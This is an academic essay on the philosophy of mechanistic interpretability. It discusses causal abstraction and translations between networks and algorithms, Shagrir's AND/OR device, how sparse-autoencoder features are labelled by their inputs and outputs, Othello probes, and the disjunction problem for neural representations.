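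With this definition, an internalist can say that states of two networks have the same causal role, relative to H, if H is an abstraction of both networks and the maps send both states to the same variable of H. Two units in one parity network and three in another could then share the role of recording whether the number of 1s so far is odd. The role has to be relative to H because every network also has a trivial abstraction with nothing between input and output, and at that level of detail the two circuits don't differ.

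### Turning one circuit into the other

In the network above, each variable of the simple model has its own group of units. Trained networks are seldom so tidy, so researchers usually allow a change of variables first. Geiger and colleagues call this a translation, and require only that one can always reverse it. The direct circuit has a translation that turns it into the two-step circuit:

B₁ = D₁, B₂ = [D₁ = D₂].

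| D₁, D₂ | B₁, B₂ | Output |
|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0, 1 | 0 |
| 0, 1 | 0, 0 | 1 |
| 1, 0 | 1, 0 | 0 |
| 1, 1 | 1, 1 | 1 |

Each row has its own pair of B values, so the translation is reversible, and the output is 1 exactly when B₁ equals B₂.

Interventions become more complicated. In the two-step circuit, forcing B₁ to 0 leaves B₂ alone. In the direct circuit, forcing D₁ to 0 does not. On the input 1, 1, 0, 1, D₁ is 1 and D₂ is 0, so B₂ is 0. If D₁ alone changes to 0, it becomes equal to D₂, and B₂ changes to 1. To keep B₂ right for every input, one has to replace two functions at once:

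D₁ := 0, D₂ := [A₃ ≠ A₄].

Forcing B₁ to 1 likewise becomes D₁ := 1 and D₂ := [A₃ = A₄]. (Geiger and colleagues print this second pair as the recipe for 0.)

For a single input, reversing B₁ while leaving B₂ alone amounts to reversing both D₁ and D₂. The output then changes, as it should, but only because D₂ changed, so reversing D₁ was unnecessary. An internalist who accepts this translation has to say that the direct circuit, which may be just a table with sixteen rows, contains a state with the same role as B₁. But the comparison of A₃ with A₄ that makes the match work was supplied by the experimenter and was never a separate step in the circuit.

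### Translations that fit any algorithm to any network

Hilary Putnam and John Searle raised a more general worry decades ago. If running a program only requires some mapping from an object's physical states to the program's states, then almost every object runs almost every program. Chalmers and others replied that the mapping must also respect causes and match the program's separate variables with separate parts of the object. Causal abstraction includes both requirements, but *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) proved that they aren't enough if any mapping is allowed, however complex.

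Their theorem has five conditions and concerns interventions that replace part of the state in one run with the corresponding part from a run on another input.

1. The possible inputs are countable, as strings of text are.
2. No layer loses information about the input.
3. Every layer has some setting that leads to each possible output.
4. The network is big enough for the algorithm to fit into it.
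5. The network solves the task.

Under these conditions, every algorithm for the task is an abstraction of the network. Roughly, since each hidden state identifies its input, a translation can treat every input as a special case. It can assign each input the values the algorithm's variables would have, and match every altered combination of values with a hidden state that happens to give the required output. This makes the translation, not the network, a lookup table much like Block's machine.

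The theorem shows that such translations exist but not that researchers would find them, so Sutter and colleagues also looked for them. They compared three kinds of translation: one left the units as they were, one could only rotate or reflect a layer's activations, and one was a reversible neural network. They fitted each translation so that a network under intervention would give the same outputs as a chosen algorithm, then measured how often the outputs matched on new examples.

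One experiment used the task of comparing two pairs, with lists of four numbers in place of single bits. The small networks trained on it were more than 99 per cent accurate. When the translations were rotations, the success rate for the two-step algorithm fell substantially in the third layer, which suggested that the network kept the two comparisons in its earlier layers. When the translations were neural networks, it did not fall. The most complex translations succeeded more than 80 per cent of the time on untrained networks with random weights, where guessing would succeed half the time.

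The other experiment used sentences like the one about Mary, John and the drink. The algorithm has one internal variable, which records the order of the two names. Among Pythia language models with 31 to 410 million parameters, only the larger ones learned the task. Before training, though, models of every size matched the algorithm perfectly under the neural-network translation. The largest model began to learn the task after about 3,000 training steps, but an eight-layer translation gave a nearly perfect match throughout training. Rotations came close to a perfect match only once the model was fully trained.

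The untrained models can't do the task, so the fifth condition fails and the theorem doesn't cover them. Most likely, the translation learned the task itself. It was a trained network with access to the model's activations, which still contained the sentence, so it could compute the answer and write it back in a form that led to the right name. The same problem arose on a smaller scale when the experimenter supplied the comparison to the direct circuit.

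Two results show that the danger is limited in practice. For an algorithm that starts by copying the first item, every kind of translation succeeded only about half the time. Sutter and colleagues attribute this to the limited capacity of their translations, but it does show that a translation can exist in principle and still be hard to find. The success rate was also low when the test sentences contained names that were absent from the data used to fit the translation.

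### Many explanations of one small network

In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) found a similar problem without any clever translation of a network's variables. They trained a network with two hidden layers of three units each to compute XOR, a function that returns 1 when exactly one of two bits is 1. The network was small enough for them to check a large number of possible explanations by computer.

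Researchers commonly look for an explanation in one of two orders. Some first find a part of the network that can do the task on its own, then work out what its units compute. Méloux and colleagues found 85 such parts that computed XOR perfectly, with an average of 535.8 consistent ways to read each part's units as logic gates, for a total of about 45,500 explanations. Other researchers start with an algorithm and search for units that match its variables under intervention. With only two candidate algorithms, Méloux and colleagues found 159 perfect matches, including some for each algorithm.

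One unit can have several readings. Suppose its activation is the sum of the two bits, so it can be 0, 1 or 2. With a threshold between 0 and 1, the unit can be read as indicating whether at least one bit is 1, and with a threshold between 1 and 2, whether both are. The other units rule out some readings but often leave more than one.

The problem grew with the size of the network. As the hidden layers went from two units to five, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 with the first method, and from 8 to 3,700 with the second. The second method found exactly one explanation in fewer than 2 per cent of the networks, and the first method never found exactly one. Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced the numbers, but only up to about four gates. In a larger network that distinguished handwritten 0s from 1s, the last few layers alone contained 3,209 parts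 that could do those layers' work.

These totals make the disagreement look worse than it is. Two explanations count as different even if they only place the same algorithm in different parts of the network, and a network may do the same thing twice. A part that can do the task alone may also contribute little when the whole network is running. The perfect matches with two different algorithms are a more serious problem for the causal-role claim, because each algorithm gives the network's states different roles, and tests that both algorithms pass can't distinguish between them.

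Méloux and colleagues point out that one can accept having several explanations of the same network. Lagrange's and Hamilton's formulations of classical mechanics make the same predictions, although they describe different underlying quantities. Similarly, if an explanation only has to help us predict and control a network, there can be several good explanations. But someone who says that two states *are* of the same kind, not just that it is useful to treat them that way, needs a reason to prefer one explanation.

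### Restricting the translations

The most common restriction is to allow only linear translations, which replace each activation with a weighted sum of activations. This rules out the translation of the direct circuit. On one input, D₁ and D₂ are both 0, and on another, D₁ is 1 and D₂ is 0. In the two-step circuit, swapping the values of B₁ between these inputs changes the output to 1 on both. Under a linear translation, swapping part of the two states subtracts something from one and adds it to the other, so the two new values of D₂ must still add up to 0 and can't both be close to 1.

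The way networks compute gives another reason for the restriction. A layer begins by multiplying and adding the activations it receives, so it can readily use whatever a weighted sum can pick out. Geiger and colleagues report that in a network trained to compare pairs, nobody found the two-step algorithm in separate groups of units, but rotating the activations was enough to reveal it. They know of no pretrained large language model in which researchers have found a causal variable that needs a non-linear translation. Small recurrent networks do have such variables. Some that were trained to repeat a sequence used the direction of an activation pattern to store a symbol's identity and the pattern's size to store its position.

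The restriction isn't a complete answer, though. Sutter and colleagues found that rotations sometimes matched an algorithm more often than the network got the task right, so even a linear translation can apparently learn some of the task. They think it natural to trust the linear results, which improved as the model's performance did, but admit they can't justify this formally. Researchers never settled the same argument about how complex a probe should be.

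Allowing all linear translations may also count too many mechanisms as the same. Only one of the two linear networks that add x₁ and x₂ uses its second hidden unit, but a linear translation turns either network into the other. No rotation does this, so someone who allows only rotations would count two mechanisms. Almudévar and Ortega (2026), in *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information*, point out more generally that representations can look different to an observer with a narrow set of maps and identical to one with a wider set. An internalist who allows all linear translations has to give up the idea that a single unit has a role of its own.

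In *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) propose a stricter test, in which an explanation must match a model's activations at every layer as well as its outputs. This would rule out an explanation that attributes intermediate steps to a lookup table that doesn't take them. But an algorithm's variables are things like "the first pair matches", while activations are lists of numbers, so checking whether they match still requires a translation between the two.

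### Judging a translation by its predictions

Geiger and colleagues, by contrast, accept that a system implements an algorithm under any reversible translation, however contrived, because an experimenter can use any such translation to control the system. But they deny that every true statement of this kind explains much, since they expect a good explanation to help predict behaviour in new circumstances.

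Suppose a child can compare a pair of shapes with a pair of faces, and can also tell an arrow pointing up from one pointing down. If she uses the two-step algorithm, she should be able to compare shapes with arrows as soon as she represents the arrows' directions in place of the faces, because the rest of the procedure is the same. A child who had memorised the answers for shapes and faces would have no answer for arrows. Geiger and colleagues also cite work by Huang and colleagues (2025) on a model that judged whether a price lay between two others. Causal variables found with linear translations helped predict how the model would do on variants of the task, such as prices in another currency.

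This test exposes the contrived translations of untrained models, which failed on new names. An ordinary test set would not have done so, since they did well on new sentences with familiar names. The new cases have to differ from the old ones in a way that is irrelevant to the algorithm.

However, prediction tests explanations, but the internalist wanted to know which states have the same role. Because the two circuits are exactly equivalent, the only open predictions are about damage or further training. These predictions depend on the circuits' internal organisation, so an internalist can use them. But different changes to the circuits may favour different translations, and the proposal includes no rule for which changes count.

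### Comparing algorithms without stating them

In *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, Sun and Toneva (2026) try to find out whether two networks work the same way without first finding out how either works. They define an interpretation as a causal model that abstracts a network at a chosen level of detail. Two interpretations are equivalent if any network that implements one also implements the other.

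Nobody can list all the networks that implement an interpretation, so Sun and Toneva use samples. They alter components of a network that don't affect how it does the task, which gives variants that should share its interpretation. Then they compare the activations of one variant with those of another variant of the same network, and with those of the second network. The comparison measures how well a linear map converts one set of activations into the other. If the two networks share an interpretation, the variant from the same network should be the closer match only about half the time. If q is the share of comparisons in which it is closer, their score is

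1 − |2q − 1|,

which is 1 when q is a half and 0 when the variant from the same network always wins.

A test of the method used six algorithms for deciding whether a list of ten numbers contains each number from 1 to 10 once. Four sort the list and two count. The test used 100 transformers built for each algorithm, all at least 96 per cent accurate. Networks with the same algorithm scored high. Different sorting algorithms averaged 0.43 with one another, but only 0.01 with the counting algorithms.

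They also tried the method on language models that complete the sentence about Mary and John. Other researchers had already examined these models by hand and found one circuit in two GPT-2 models and a different one across the Pythia family. Scores averaged 0.73 and 0.92 within the two families and 0.13 between them, although a few pairs from different families scored higher than expected.

These graded scores are useful to an internalist, because Block and Stich both needed some measure of similarity to avoid the conclusion that only exact duplicates share a role. The score of 0.43 fits the natural judgement that two ways of sorting are more alike than sorting and counting. But the method still requires a restriction on translations. Sun and Toneva's definition of an implementation depends on which maps between networks and interpretations are allowed, and they acknowledge that if all maps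 are allowed, Sutter and colleagues' result applies. Using the method also requires knowing which components don't matter, so for the language models Sun and Toneva relied on circuits that others had found.

The internalist can therefore have a workable standard if she specifies a level of detail and a class of translations. For neural networks, she can justify choosing linear translations by how later layers use the outputs of earlier ones, without mentioning the outside world. An externalist can ask whether every system's internals provide such a reason.

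### One device, two logical functions

Oron Shagrir, a philosopher of computation, argued in *Content, computation and externalism* (2001) that it does not. His example is an electrical device whose voltages can be grouped in more than one way. In one grouping, a voltage is low if it is under 2.5 volts, middle if between 2.5 and 5, and high if over 5. The device has two inputs, and its output is high if both are high, low if both are low, and middle otherwise.

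Someone who treats only high voltages as 1 will describe the device as an AND gate, which outputs 1 if both inputs are 1. Someone who treats both middle and high voltages as 1 will describe it as an OR gate, which outputs 1 if at least one input is 1.

| Input voltages | Output voltage | Only high counts as 1 | Middle and high count as 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| low, low | low | 0, 0 → 0 | 0, 0 → 0 |
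| low, middle | middle | 0, 0 → 0 | 0, 1 → 1 |
| low, high | middle | 0, 1 → 0 | 0, 1 → 1 |
| middle, middle | middle | 0, 0 → 0 | 1, 1 → 1 |
| middle, high | middle | 0, 1 → 0 | 1, 1 → 1 |
| high, high | high | 1, 1 → 1 | 1, 1 → 1 |

Both descriptions are correct in every row, so both gates are exact causal abstractions of the device. Neither description requires a change of variables, so allowing only linear translations doesn't help to choose between them.

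A device's surroundings can determine which logical function it computes. Imagine identical alarm boxes in two factories, each containing Shagrir's device and connected to two smoke sensors. The alarm gets louder as the output voltage rises, and the guards come when it is louder than usual. In the first factory the air is clean, so a sensor normally sends a low voltage, and sends a middle one when it detects smoke. The usual output is low, and it rises to middle if either sensor detects smoke. In the second factory the air is dusty, so a sensor normally sends a middle voltage, and sends a high one when it detects smoke. The usual output is middle, and it rises to high only if both sensors detect smoke. An engineer would say that the box works as an OR gate in the first factory and as an AND gate in the second, although the boxes are identical.

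In Shagrir (2022), *The Nature of Physical Computation*, this kind of case supports what he calls his master argument. It runs roughly as follows.

1. A physical system can implement several logical functions at once.
2. When we explain how the system performs a task, we classify its states by only one of them.
3. The contents that the states have in the task determine which one.
4. So content helps to individuate computational states.

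An internalist can reply to premise 2 that we should use the finer description, which has three voltage levels and covers both factories. *Miscomputing Individualistically* describes a principle from Gualtiero Piccinini's mechanistic theory of computation that supports this reply. On that theory, the way a mechanism's components function and fit together determines how to group voltages. If a system responds the same way to a whole range of voltages, that range is one digit. The alarm box responds differently to low, middle and high inputs, so it has three digits, whatever anyone uses it for. If the box ignores differences within each range, there is no reason to divide the voltages further.

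The finer description also gives better predictions. Suppose a third factory has clean air at one sensor and dusty air at the other. Without smoke, the inputs are low and middle. Smoke at the first sensor makes them middle and middle, smoke at the second makes them low and high, and smoke at both makes them middle and high. The output is middle in all four cases, so the guards never come. An engineer who thought of the box only as an OR gate, or only as an AND gate, would not expect this failure, but she could predict it from the table of voltages and the facts about the air.

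Shagrir, in *On Egan's Conception of Computation*, makes this point against Egan in particular because she holds that the mathematical function a mechanism computes is an essential part of the theory of that mechanism. He argues that if the theory doesn't distinguish the OR explanation from the AND explanation, the mathematical function is only a convenient way of talking and not part of the theory. Egan answers in *Author's Reply to Oron Shagrir* that how the device reacts to given inputs depends on its internal causal organisation. She agrees that external facts also matter, but says they are facts about causes, such as which voltages reach the sensors, and not about what represents what.

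Egan seems right about the alarm boxes. We can explain when the guards come in each factory from the device's table, the voltages the sensors send and the guards' habits, without mentioning what a voltage is about. She can also keep her view of mathematical functions by saying that the device computes the function with three values, which is as much a mathematical function as AND or OR. But she then has to accept that AND and OR are not part of the theory of this device, however natural it is for an engineer to use them.

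Even if content did determine the grouping, it would not have to be broad content, which depends on a system's surroundings. Shagrir's 2001 article concludes only that computational theories classify states by content. He leaves open whether that classification also depends on the system's surroundings, and says the answer depends on whether psychological content does.

The internalist's reply is easiest to accept for a device with three levels. A language model's activations can take a vast number of values, and later layers respond to many small differences between them. A description that included every difference that affects the model's responses might be hardly simpler than the model itself. Researchers have to ignore some differences to get a usable explanation, and which ones they can safely ignore depends partly on the inputs the model will receive. Calling the alarm box an OR gate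 is harmless in the clean factory, where its sensors never send a high voltage, but it would mislead someone who moved the box to the dusty factory.

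## Features defined by what they track

Researchers usually name each unit in a sparse autoencoder after the inputs that activate it. They do this because the autoencoder can have millions of unnamed units, and they have no equivalent of the short table of voltages that an engineer can use to check whether the alarm box is an OR gate.

### How a feature gets its label

Researchers run the model on a large body of text, record each unit's activation at every token, and collect the passages that activate each unit most. They then ask another language model, the explainer, to label each unit by what its passages have in common. *Position* (Peng, Movva and colleagues, 2026) describes a version in which the explainer also sees passages with low activations, for contrast. To score a label, researchers have a language model mark which texts fit it, then check how well the marks agree with the unit's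 activations. This procedure has produced labels such as "Byzantine Empire", "meningitis symptoms" and "everything's bigger in Texas".

Such a label describes what the feature tracks. It covers only half of what a sparse autoencoder's unit consists of. If x is the list of the model's activations at one token, unit i computes

zᵢ = σ(x · eᵢ + bᵢ),

where eᵢ is a list of weights, bᵢ is a number, and σ is a function that sets most results to zero. The autoencoder then adds zᵢdᵢ to its reconstruction of x, where dᵢ is another list of weights. Liu and Deng (2026), in *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?*, therefore treat a feature as a pair, in which eᵢ reads from the model's activations and dᵢ writes to them. The passages that activate a unit are evidence about eᵢ. When a researcher amplifies the unit, she changes the model's activations along dᵢ. In some autoencoders eᵢ and dᵢ are closely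 aligned, but nothing in the formula requires this.

Researchers can also label a feature by its effect on the model's output. *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions* (Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues, 2025) proposes two ways to do this. The first multiplies dᵢ by the matrix that the model uses at its last step to score every token, then shows the explainer the 50 highest-scoring and 50 lowest-scoring tokens. This takes a single calculation, but it skips the layers between the feature and that last step. In the second, an intervention, researchers fix the unit at a high value while the model reads 32 random snippets of text, then give the explainer the tokens whose scores change most on average.

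### When the two labels disagree

Gur-Arieh and colleagues compared the labels on about 12,000 features, some of them ordinary neurons, from four language models with up to 8 billion parameters. In an input test, a language model used each label to write five sentences that should activate the feature and five that shouldn't. The label passed if the feature's average activation was higher on the first five. In an output test, the researchers amplified the feature while its model continued openings such as "I think", and did the same with two random features. Another language model then chose which of the three sets of texts matched the label, so guessing would succeed a third of the time.

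Labels based on activating passages did better on the input test and those based on outputs did better on the output test, often by a large margin (up to 15 to 30 per cent). Labels that combined both kinds of evidence usually did best on both tests. The output test is noisy, though, and even the best labels matched the right texts only about two-thirds of the time for features of the model's main stream of activations, and about half the time for features taken from inside individual layers.

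One of their examples shows why it helps to combine input-side and output-side labels. A feature is active in sentences about competition in business and finance, and amplifying it makes the model write about war. Together, these facts suggest that the feature helps produce phrases like "trade war" and "bidding war". A researcher with only the input-side label would expect amplification to produce text about finance, and one with only the output-side label might expect the feature to be active in military histories.

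Gur-Arieh and colleagues also compared the input-side and output-side labels for 100 features of a model with 2 billion parameters. The labels were similar for 41 per cent of the features. For 23 per cent, the output-side label was a more general version of the input-side label, and for another 23 per cent, the two labels described complementary aspects. They found no clear relation for the remaining 13 per cent. They considered only labels that had passed both tests, so disagreement may be more common among features in general.

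An input-side label also depends on which texts the researchers collected. Some features, called dead features, never activate on any of them. Gur-Arieh and colleagues took 1,850 dead features, worked out which tokens each one promoted or suppressed, and built new prompts from those tokens. This activated 62 per cent of the dead features in the main stream of activations and 9 per cent of those inside the layers. Most of the revived features needed only a single well-chosen token. A feature's effect on outputs can therefore be a clue to what it tracks.

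The difference between the labels matters most to someone who wants to steer a model, which means amplifying a feature to change what the model writes. *SAEs Are Good for Steering -- If You Select the Right Features* (Arad et al., 2025) scores each feature using the tokens that its write direction favours. The input score is high if those tokens match the text that activates the feature, and the output score is high if they match what the model writes when the feature is amplified. In Google's Gemma 2 models, features with high output scores were much better for steering, while those with high input scores were relatively ineffective, even when they looked relevant to the topic. *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) similarly finds that the features whose activations correlate best with a behaviour are not the best ones for producing it.

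### Features that direct attention

Both kinds of label describe a feature by the words that activate it or the words it promotes, but some features affect which tokens the model draws information from. In a transformer, an attention head computes two lists of numbers from the activations at each token, a query and a key. A token takes in most of its information from the tokens whose keys best match its query. A feature that changes a token's key can make later tokens draw on that token without making any particular word more likely.

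Liu and Deng looked for such features by calculating from the weights how each feature would change the queries and keys in the next layer. They called a feature a query specialist if, in at least one head, it would direct more than 95 per cent of the attention to ten other features. They then removed query specialists one at a time while a model processed real prompts, and compared the effect with that of removing another feature that was active at the same token and had a write direction of similar size. Removing the specialist changed the attention in the predicted head far more, by a median ratio that ranged from 43 to 2,161 across their tests. For features that attract attention through their keys, the median ratio ranged from 9 to 37.

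They point out that a feature can have a precise role in routing attention without matching a recognisable token on either side. In the two Gemma 2 models they studied, features that matched a coherent group of tokens were generally less involved in attention than features that didn't. In Llama 3.1, however, early-layer features that recognised particular input words could be more involved in attention than the rest.

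A feature that matches no token may still have a clear label based on the inputs it responds to, such as the start of a quotation. But neither that label nor a list of the words the feature promotes would show its effect on attention. To find that effect, researchers have to look at what later parts of the model do with the feature.

### One feature in many contexts

An output-side label also assumes that a feature has much the same effect each time. When researchers remove unit i from a reconstruction, they always subtract zᵢdᵢ, so the change has the same direction in every context. Later layers can turn that change into quite different changes in the model's output. Hoang, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions*, measured how different they are. If Δ_c is the list of changes in all the token scores when the feature is removed in context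 c, then the feature has one stable effect when the average of

(Δ_c · Δ_c′) / (‖Δ_c‖ ‖Δ_c′‖)

over all pairs of contexts is close to 1.

They distinguish two possible roles for a feature. A value-like feature is tied to fixed information, such as the country a city is in. A pointer-like feature supports an operation on whatever the prompt supplies, such as copying the word that followed an earlier phrase. To find pointer-like features, they looked for ones that were active in at least 90 per cent of a task's examples, whatever words the examples contained. In one task, the model had to learn from the prompt which label went with which arbitrary words. Removing nine such features reduced its accuracy from 100 to 18 per cent, while removing nine others with similar activations left it at 94 per cent on average.

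Very few features had stable effects. Hoang and colleagues selected 239 pointer-like features, counting a feature once for each task in which it appeared. The effects of 159 fitted none of the patterns their method could identify. Of the other 80, 74 had effects scattered over many directions, and three had effects in one consistent direction. Among the 10,632 value-like features with enough data, 25 had effects in one consistent direction. A further 14 to 36 per cent, depending on the type of autoencoder, had effects with a simpler structure, usually spread over several directions. These numbers come from one layer of a model with 2 billion parameters, so larger models may differ.

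The copying example suggests that features can have a stable causal role despite these results. A feature that helps to copy "apple" in one prompt and "car" in another raises the scores of different words, so its effects point in different directions, but its role is the same if we describe it as raising the score of the word to be copied. A causal role can depend on context in a regular way, just as a thermostat turns the heating on or off depending on the temperature. The results count against describing a feature's role by a fixed list of words, and against trying to steer every feature with a fixed push.

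### Inputs that the label covers and the feature misses

A label can be inaccurate even as a description of what the feature tracks. The usual procedure starts from passages that activated the feature, so it shows whether those passages fit the label, but not whether the feature is active on all other inputs that fit it. If A is the event that the feature is active and L is the event that the input fits its label, the procedure provides evidence about P(L | A) but not P(A | L).

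Suppose an autoencoder has one feature labelled "mathematics" and another for algebra. Training rewards the autoencoder for using few units at once, so the mathematics feature may stay inactive on passages that the algebra feature already covers, which researchers call absorption. If 30 of 100 mathematical passages are about algebra and the mathematics feature stays inactive on all of them, it misses 30 per cent of the passages it should cover, even though every passage that activates it fits its label.

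Tian, Tian and Hu (2025), in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, measured such misses without relying on labels. They gave a language model 15 passages that activated a feature and asked it to write ten similar ones. A feature's sensitivity is the share of these new passages that activate it. Most of the 2,061 features they tested, from an autoencoder with about a million units, had high sensitivity. But of the 1,347 features with the clearest labels, 82 were active on no more than half of the new passages, and 23 on no more than a fifth.

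Poor writing is unlikely to explain most of the cases in which a new passage failed to activate a feature. People who didn't know which passages had activated the feature rated 79 per cent of the failures indistinguishable from the original examples, against 83 per cent of the passages that had activated it. The comparison included only 62 failures.

Average sensitivity also fell as autoencoders grew, from 0.92–0.94 with about 65,000 units to 0.85–0.87 with a million. Tian and colleagues excluded rare features and those that depended on long passages, which together made up 79 per cent of the features in the largest autoencoders. The figures may not hold for the excluded features. Someone using a feature labelled "harmful requests" to detect such requests would need to know its sensitivity, because the feature can miss some of them despite its label.

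### Mine and yours

Two labels can also describe closely related information even when only one of them matches the variable that the network uses. In Kenneth Li and colleagues' Othello network, for example, a probe had to be a small neural network itself to read off the colour of each tile accurately. Linear probes, which only compute weighted sums, did much worse, and Geiger and colleagues cite this result as a case where a network seemed to represent something non-linearly.

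In *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (2023), Neel Nanda, Andrew Lee and Martin Wattenberg trained linear probes to detect whether a tile belonged to the player about to move or to the opponent, instead of whether it was black or white. These probes were almost perfectly accurate.

The arithmetic shows why changing the label could matter so much. Let s be 1 for a black tile and −1 for a white one, and let t be 1 when Black is about to move and −1 when White is. The tile belongs to the player about to move if m = s × t is 1.

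| Tile | Player about to move | s | t | m | Whose tile |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| black | Black | 1 | 1 | 1 | mine |
| black | White | 1 | −1 | −1 | yours |
| white | Black | −1 | 1 | −1 | yours |
| white | White | −1 | −1 | 1 | mine |

The values m and t determine the colour, since s = m × t. But the tile is black exactly when m equals t, and, as with D₁ and D₂, no weighted sum with a threshold can detect that. So if the network stores m and t, a linear probe for colour will fail even though the activations contain the information.

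It makes sense for the network to store m because it predicts the moves of both players. A move in Othello is legal only if it traps some of the opponent's tiles between the new tile and another of the player's own. The network can use one rule for both players if it labels tiles "mine" and "yours", but it would need a separate version for each player if it labeled them "black" and "white".

Li and colleagues turned a black tile white by changing the network's activations, but this doesn't show whether the variable is colour or ownership, because on any one turn, changing a tile's colour also changes its owner. Making the same change to the activations on different turns can distinguish the two. If the variable is colour, a change that turns a black tile white should do so whoever is about to move. If it is ownership, the change should turn a black tile white on Black's turn and a white tile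 black on White's turn. Nanda and colleagues pushed activations along the directions for "mine" and "yours", and the network's predicted moves changed as they should if the tile had changed owner.

On each turn, "mine" picks out the same tiles as either "black" or "white". A list of the tiles that the network's states refer to on that turn therefore wouldn't show which variable the network uses. In this respect, the state is like "the current database" in the two copies of the model.

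### Computation that is hard to see in the activations

D₁ tracked a property but had no effect. Conversely, a network can rely on something that is barely visible in its activations. *Representation Biases* (Andrew Lampinen and colleagues, 2025) discusses experiments in which networks learned to compute a simple property of an input and a complicated one. Even when a network computed both equally well, the simple property could account for much more of the variation in its activations.

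A small example shows how this is possible. Let a and b each be 1 or −1 at random, and let a network store them in two units,

u = 10a and v = b.

The variance of u is 100 and the variance of v is 1, so u accounts for about 99 per cent of the variation. Let the output be 0.1u + v, which equals a + b, so both properties affect it equally. A researcher who looked only at the largest pattern in the activations would find a and miss b. A sparse autoencoder could do the same, because it is trained to reproduce activations accurately, and ignoring v would leave out only about 1 per cent of the variation.

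Lampinen and colleagues also give an extreme case, homomorphic encryption, which lets a computer calculate with encrypted numbers without decrypting them. In a toy version, we encode each number by cubing it and taking the remainder after dividing by 33. Then 2 becomes 8, 3 becomes 27 and 4 becomes 31, so neighbouring numbers don't have neighbouring codes. To multiply 2 by 4, we multiply their codes, 8 and 31, to get 248, and take the remainder again, which is 17. This is the code for 8, the correct answer, since 8³ = 512 also leaves 17. The system multiplies correctly even though none of its states resembles the number it stands for.

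A table of 33 rows would be enough to break this toy code, but real schemes use numbers so large that nobody can practically read the data without the key. The example shows that a failed search for a tracking label is weak evidence that the system isn't computing with the property. It doesn't show that language models hide their computations this way, since ordinary training gives a network no obvious reason to encrypt anything.

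### Harding's three conditions

In 2023 the philosopher Jacqueline Harding, one of Geiger's colleagues, set out the three conditions that the group applied to B₁ and D₁. A state R must carry information about a property P, the system must use that information in its task, and R must be able to misrepresent P.

The information condition concerns tracking, and the use condition concerns causal role. R meets the use condition only if the system uses the information about P, so it isn't enough for R to have some effect. For example, a unit might be active when a picture shows a cat, but have no effect except to make a caption longer. Changing the unit would change the output, but only in a way unrelated to cats.

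Misrepresentation involves both tracking and causal role. R must normally occur with P, or there would be nothing for it to misrepresent, and the rest of the system must use R as a sign of P even when P is absent.

Harding uses the conditions to criticise particular methods. One popular method trains a linear probe for a property, removes the direction it found from the activations, and repeats until no linear probe can find the property. If the model then does worse at a task, researchers conclude that it used the property. Williams and colleagues report Harding's objection that this method fails to distinguish the proposed content from other content that could be confused with it. Suppose most plural subjects in the test sentences end in "s". Erasing all linear information about plurals will also erase much of the information about final letters, so if the model then chooses the wrong verbs,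 it might have been using either plurals or final letters. Probes that seem to detect whether a statement is true have the same problem, since true statements may share other properties.

By these conditions, an input-side label is a hypothesis that still needs two kinds of support. Output-side evidence supplies some of it, but a list of the words a feature promotes doesn't show that the model uses the information in the input-side label. For the feature active in business competition, it would help to test whether the model completes "the two firms entered a bidding" with "war" less often without the feature, and what happens when the feature is active in a sentence that doesn't involve competition.

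### Cat, or cat or fox

The misrepresentation condition is the hardest to establish, because of what Fodor called the disjunction problem. If a unit is active for cats and for some foxes at dusk, we can say either that it represents cats and misrepresents the foxes, or that it represents the property of being a cat or a fox at dusk and misrepresents neither.

If we choose labels by correlation alone, the longer label will always win. If the unit is active for 970 cats and 30 foxes, "cat" fits 97 per cent of its activations and "cat or fox at dusk" fits them all. We can extend the label to cover each new mistake, as with Segal's "crackdow". We can also narrow a label to exclude inputs that the feature misses. A mathematics feature that is inactive on algebra could be missing part of its subject, or it could be a perfectly sensitive feature for mathematics other than algebra.

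Geiger and colleagues face a version of this problem when a trained network almost matches the two-step circuit. The network behaves as if one pair of different inputs were the same. We could say that it runs the two-step algorithm but misrepresents that pair, or that it perfectly runs a slightly different algorithm that treats the pair as a special case. They suggest that the simpler algorithm may still explain more, perhaps because the larger system tends to correct the odd result as an error, or because simpler algorithms predict better in general.

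Philosophers have tried to solve the disjunction problem in several other ways. On Dretske's theory, a state represents what it acquired the function of indicating during learning. That gives a plausible answer for an image classifier trained on pictures labelled "cat", at least if none of them showed a fox. It works less well for a sparse autoencoder, because training rewarded its units only for reproducing the model's activations, not for indicating bridges or cats. One could appeal to the training of the underlying model instead, but a language model learns to predict tokens, and a passage about a fox isn't labelled as such.

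Fodor proposed that foxes activate the unit only because cats do. If cats stopped activating it, foxes would stop too, but if foxes stopped, cats would still activate it. Researchers could try something like this by training a network to stop responding to one animal and then testing it on the other. But the experiment might equally well support the label "cat-shaped thing". If cats activate the unit only because they are cat-shaped, then by the same reasoning the fox is a correct case.

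The unit's effects can partly help us choose between the labels "cat" and "cat or fox". If later layers use the unit to produce "cat", "whiskers" and "purr", a fox that activates it leads to the wrong words. If they use it only to produce "small animal", we have no reason to call its response to a fox a mistake. The choice of label matters little for explaining why the network printed "cat" on this occasion, because the picture activated the unit and the unit raised the score of "cat" whichever label is correct. It does matter for explaining why the answer was a mistake, since that requires a standard the answer failed to meet.

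### Predicting when a state will occur

The best defence of tracking labels is that they let us predict when a feature will be active. An output-side label alone doesn't let us do this. Someone who knows only that a feature promotes the word "war" doesn't know in which texts it will do so. To explain a particular output, we need to know why the feature was active on that input as well as what it did.

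This defence doesn't conflict with the causal-role claim, since a state's causal role includes its causes. Gur-Arieh and colleagues tested those causes experimentally by writing new sentences to fit a label and running them through a model. If an input-side label passes such tests, it correctly describes part of the causal role, but that doesn't show that it also describes the state's effects.

Tracking labels are also short. Without words like "cat", we would have to describe the causes of a unit's activity as an enormous list of pixel arrangements. That list would cover only the pictures we had examined, whereas the word "cat" lets us predict how the unit will respond to a new picture. Referring to things outside the system can therefore be the only usable way to state a causal role.

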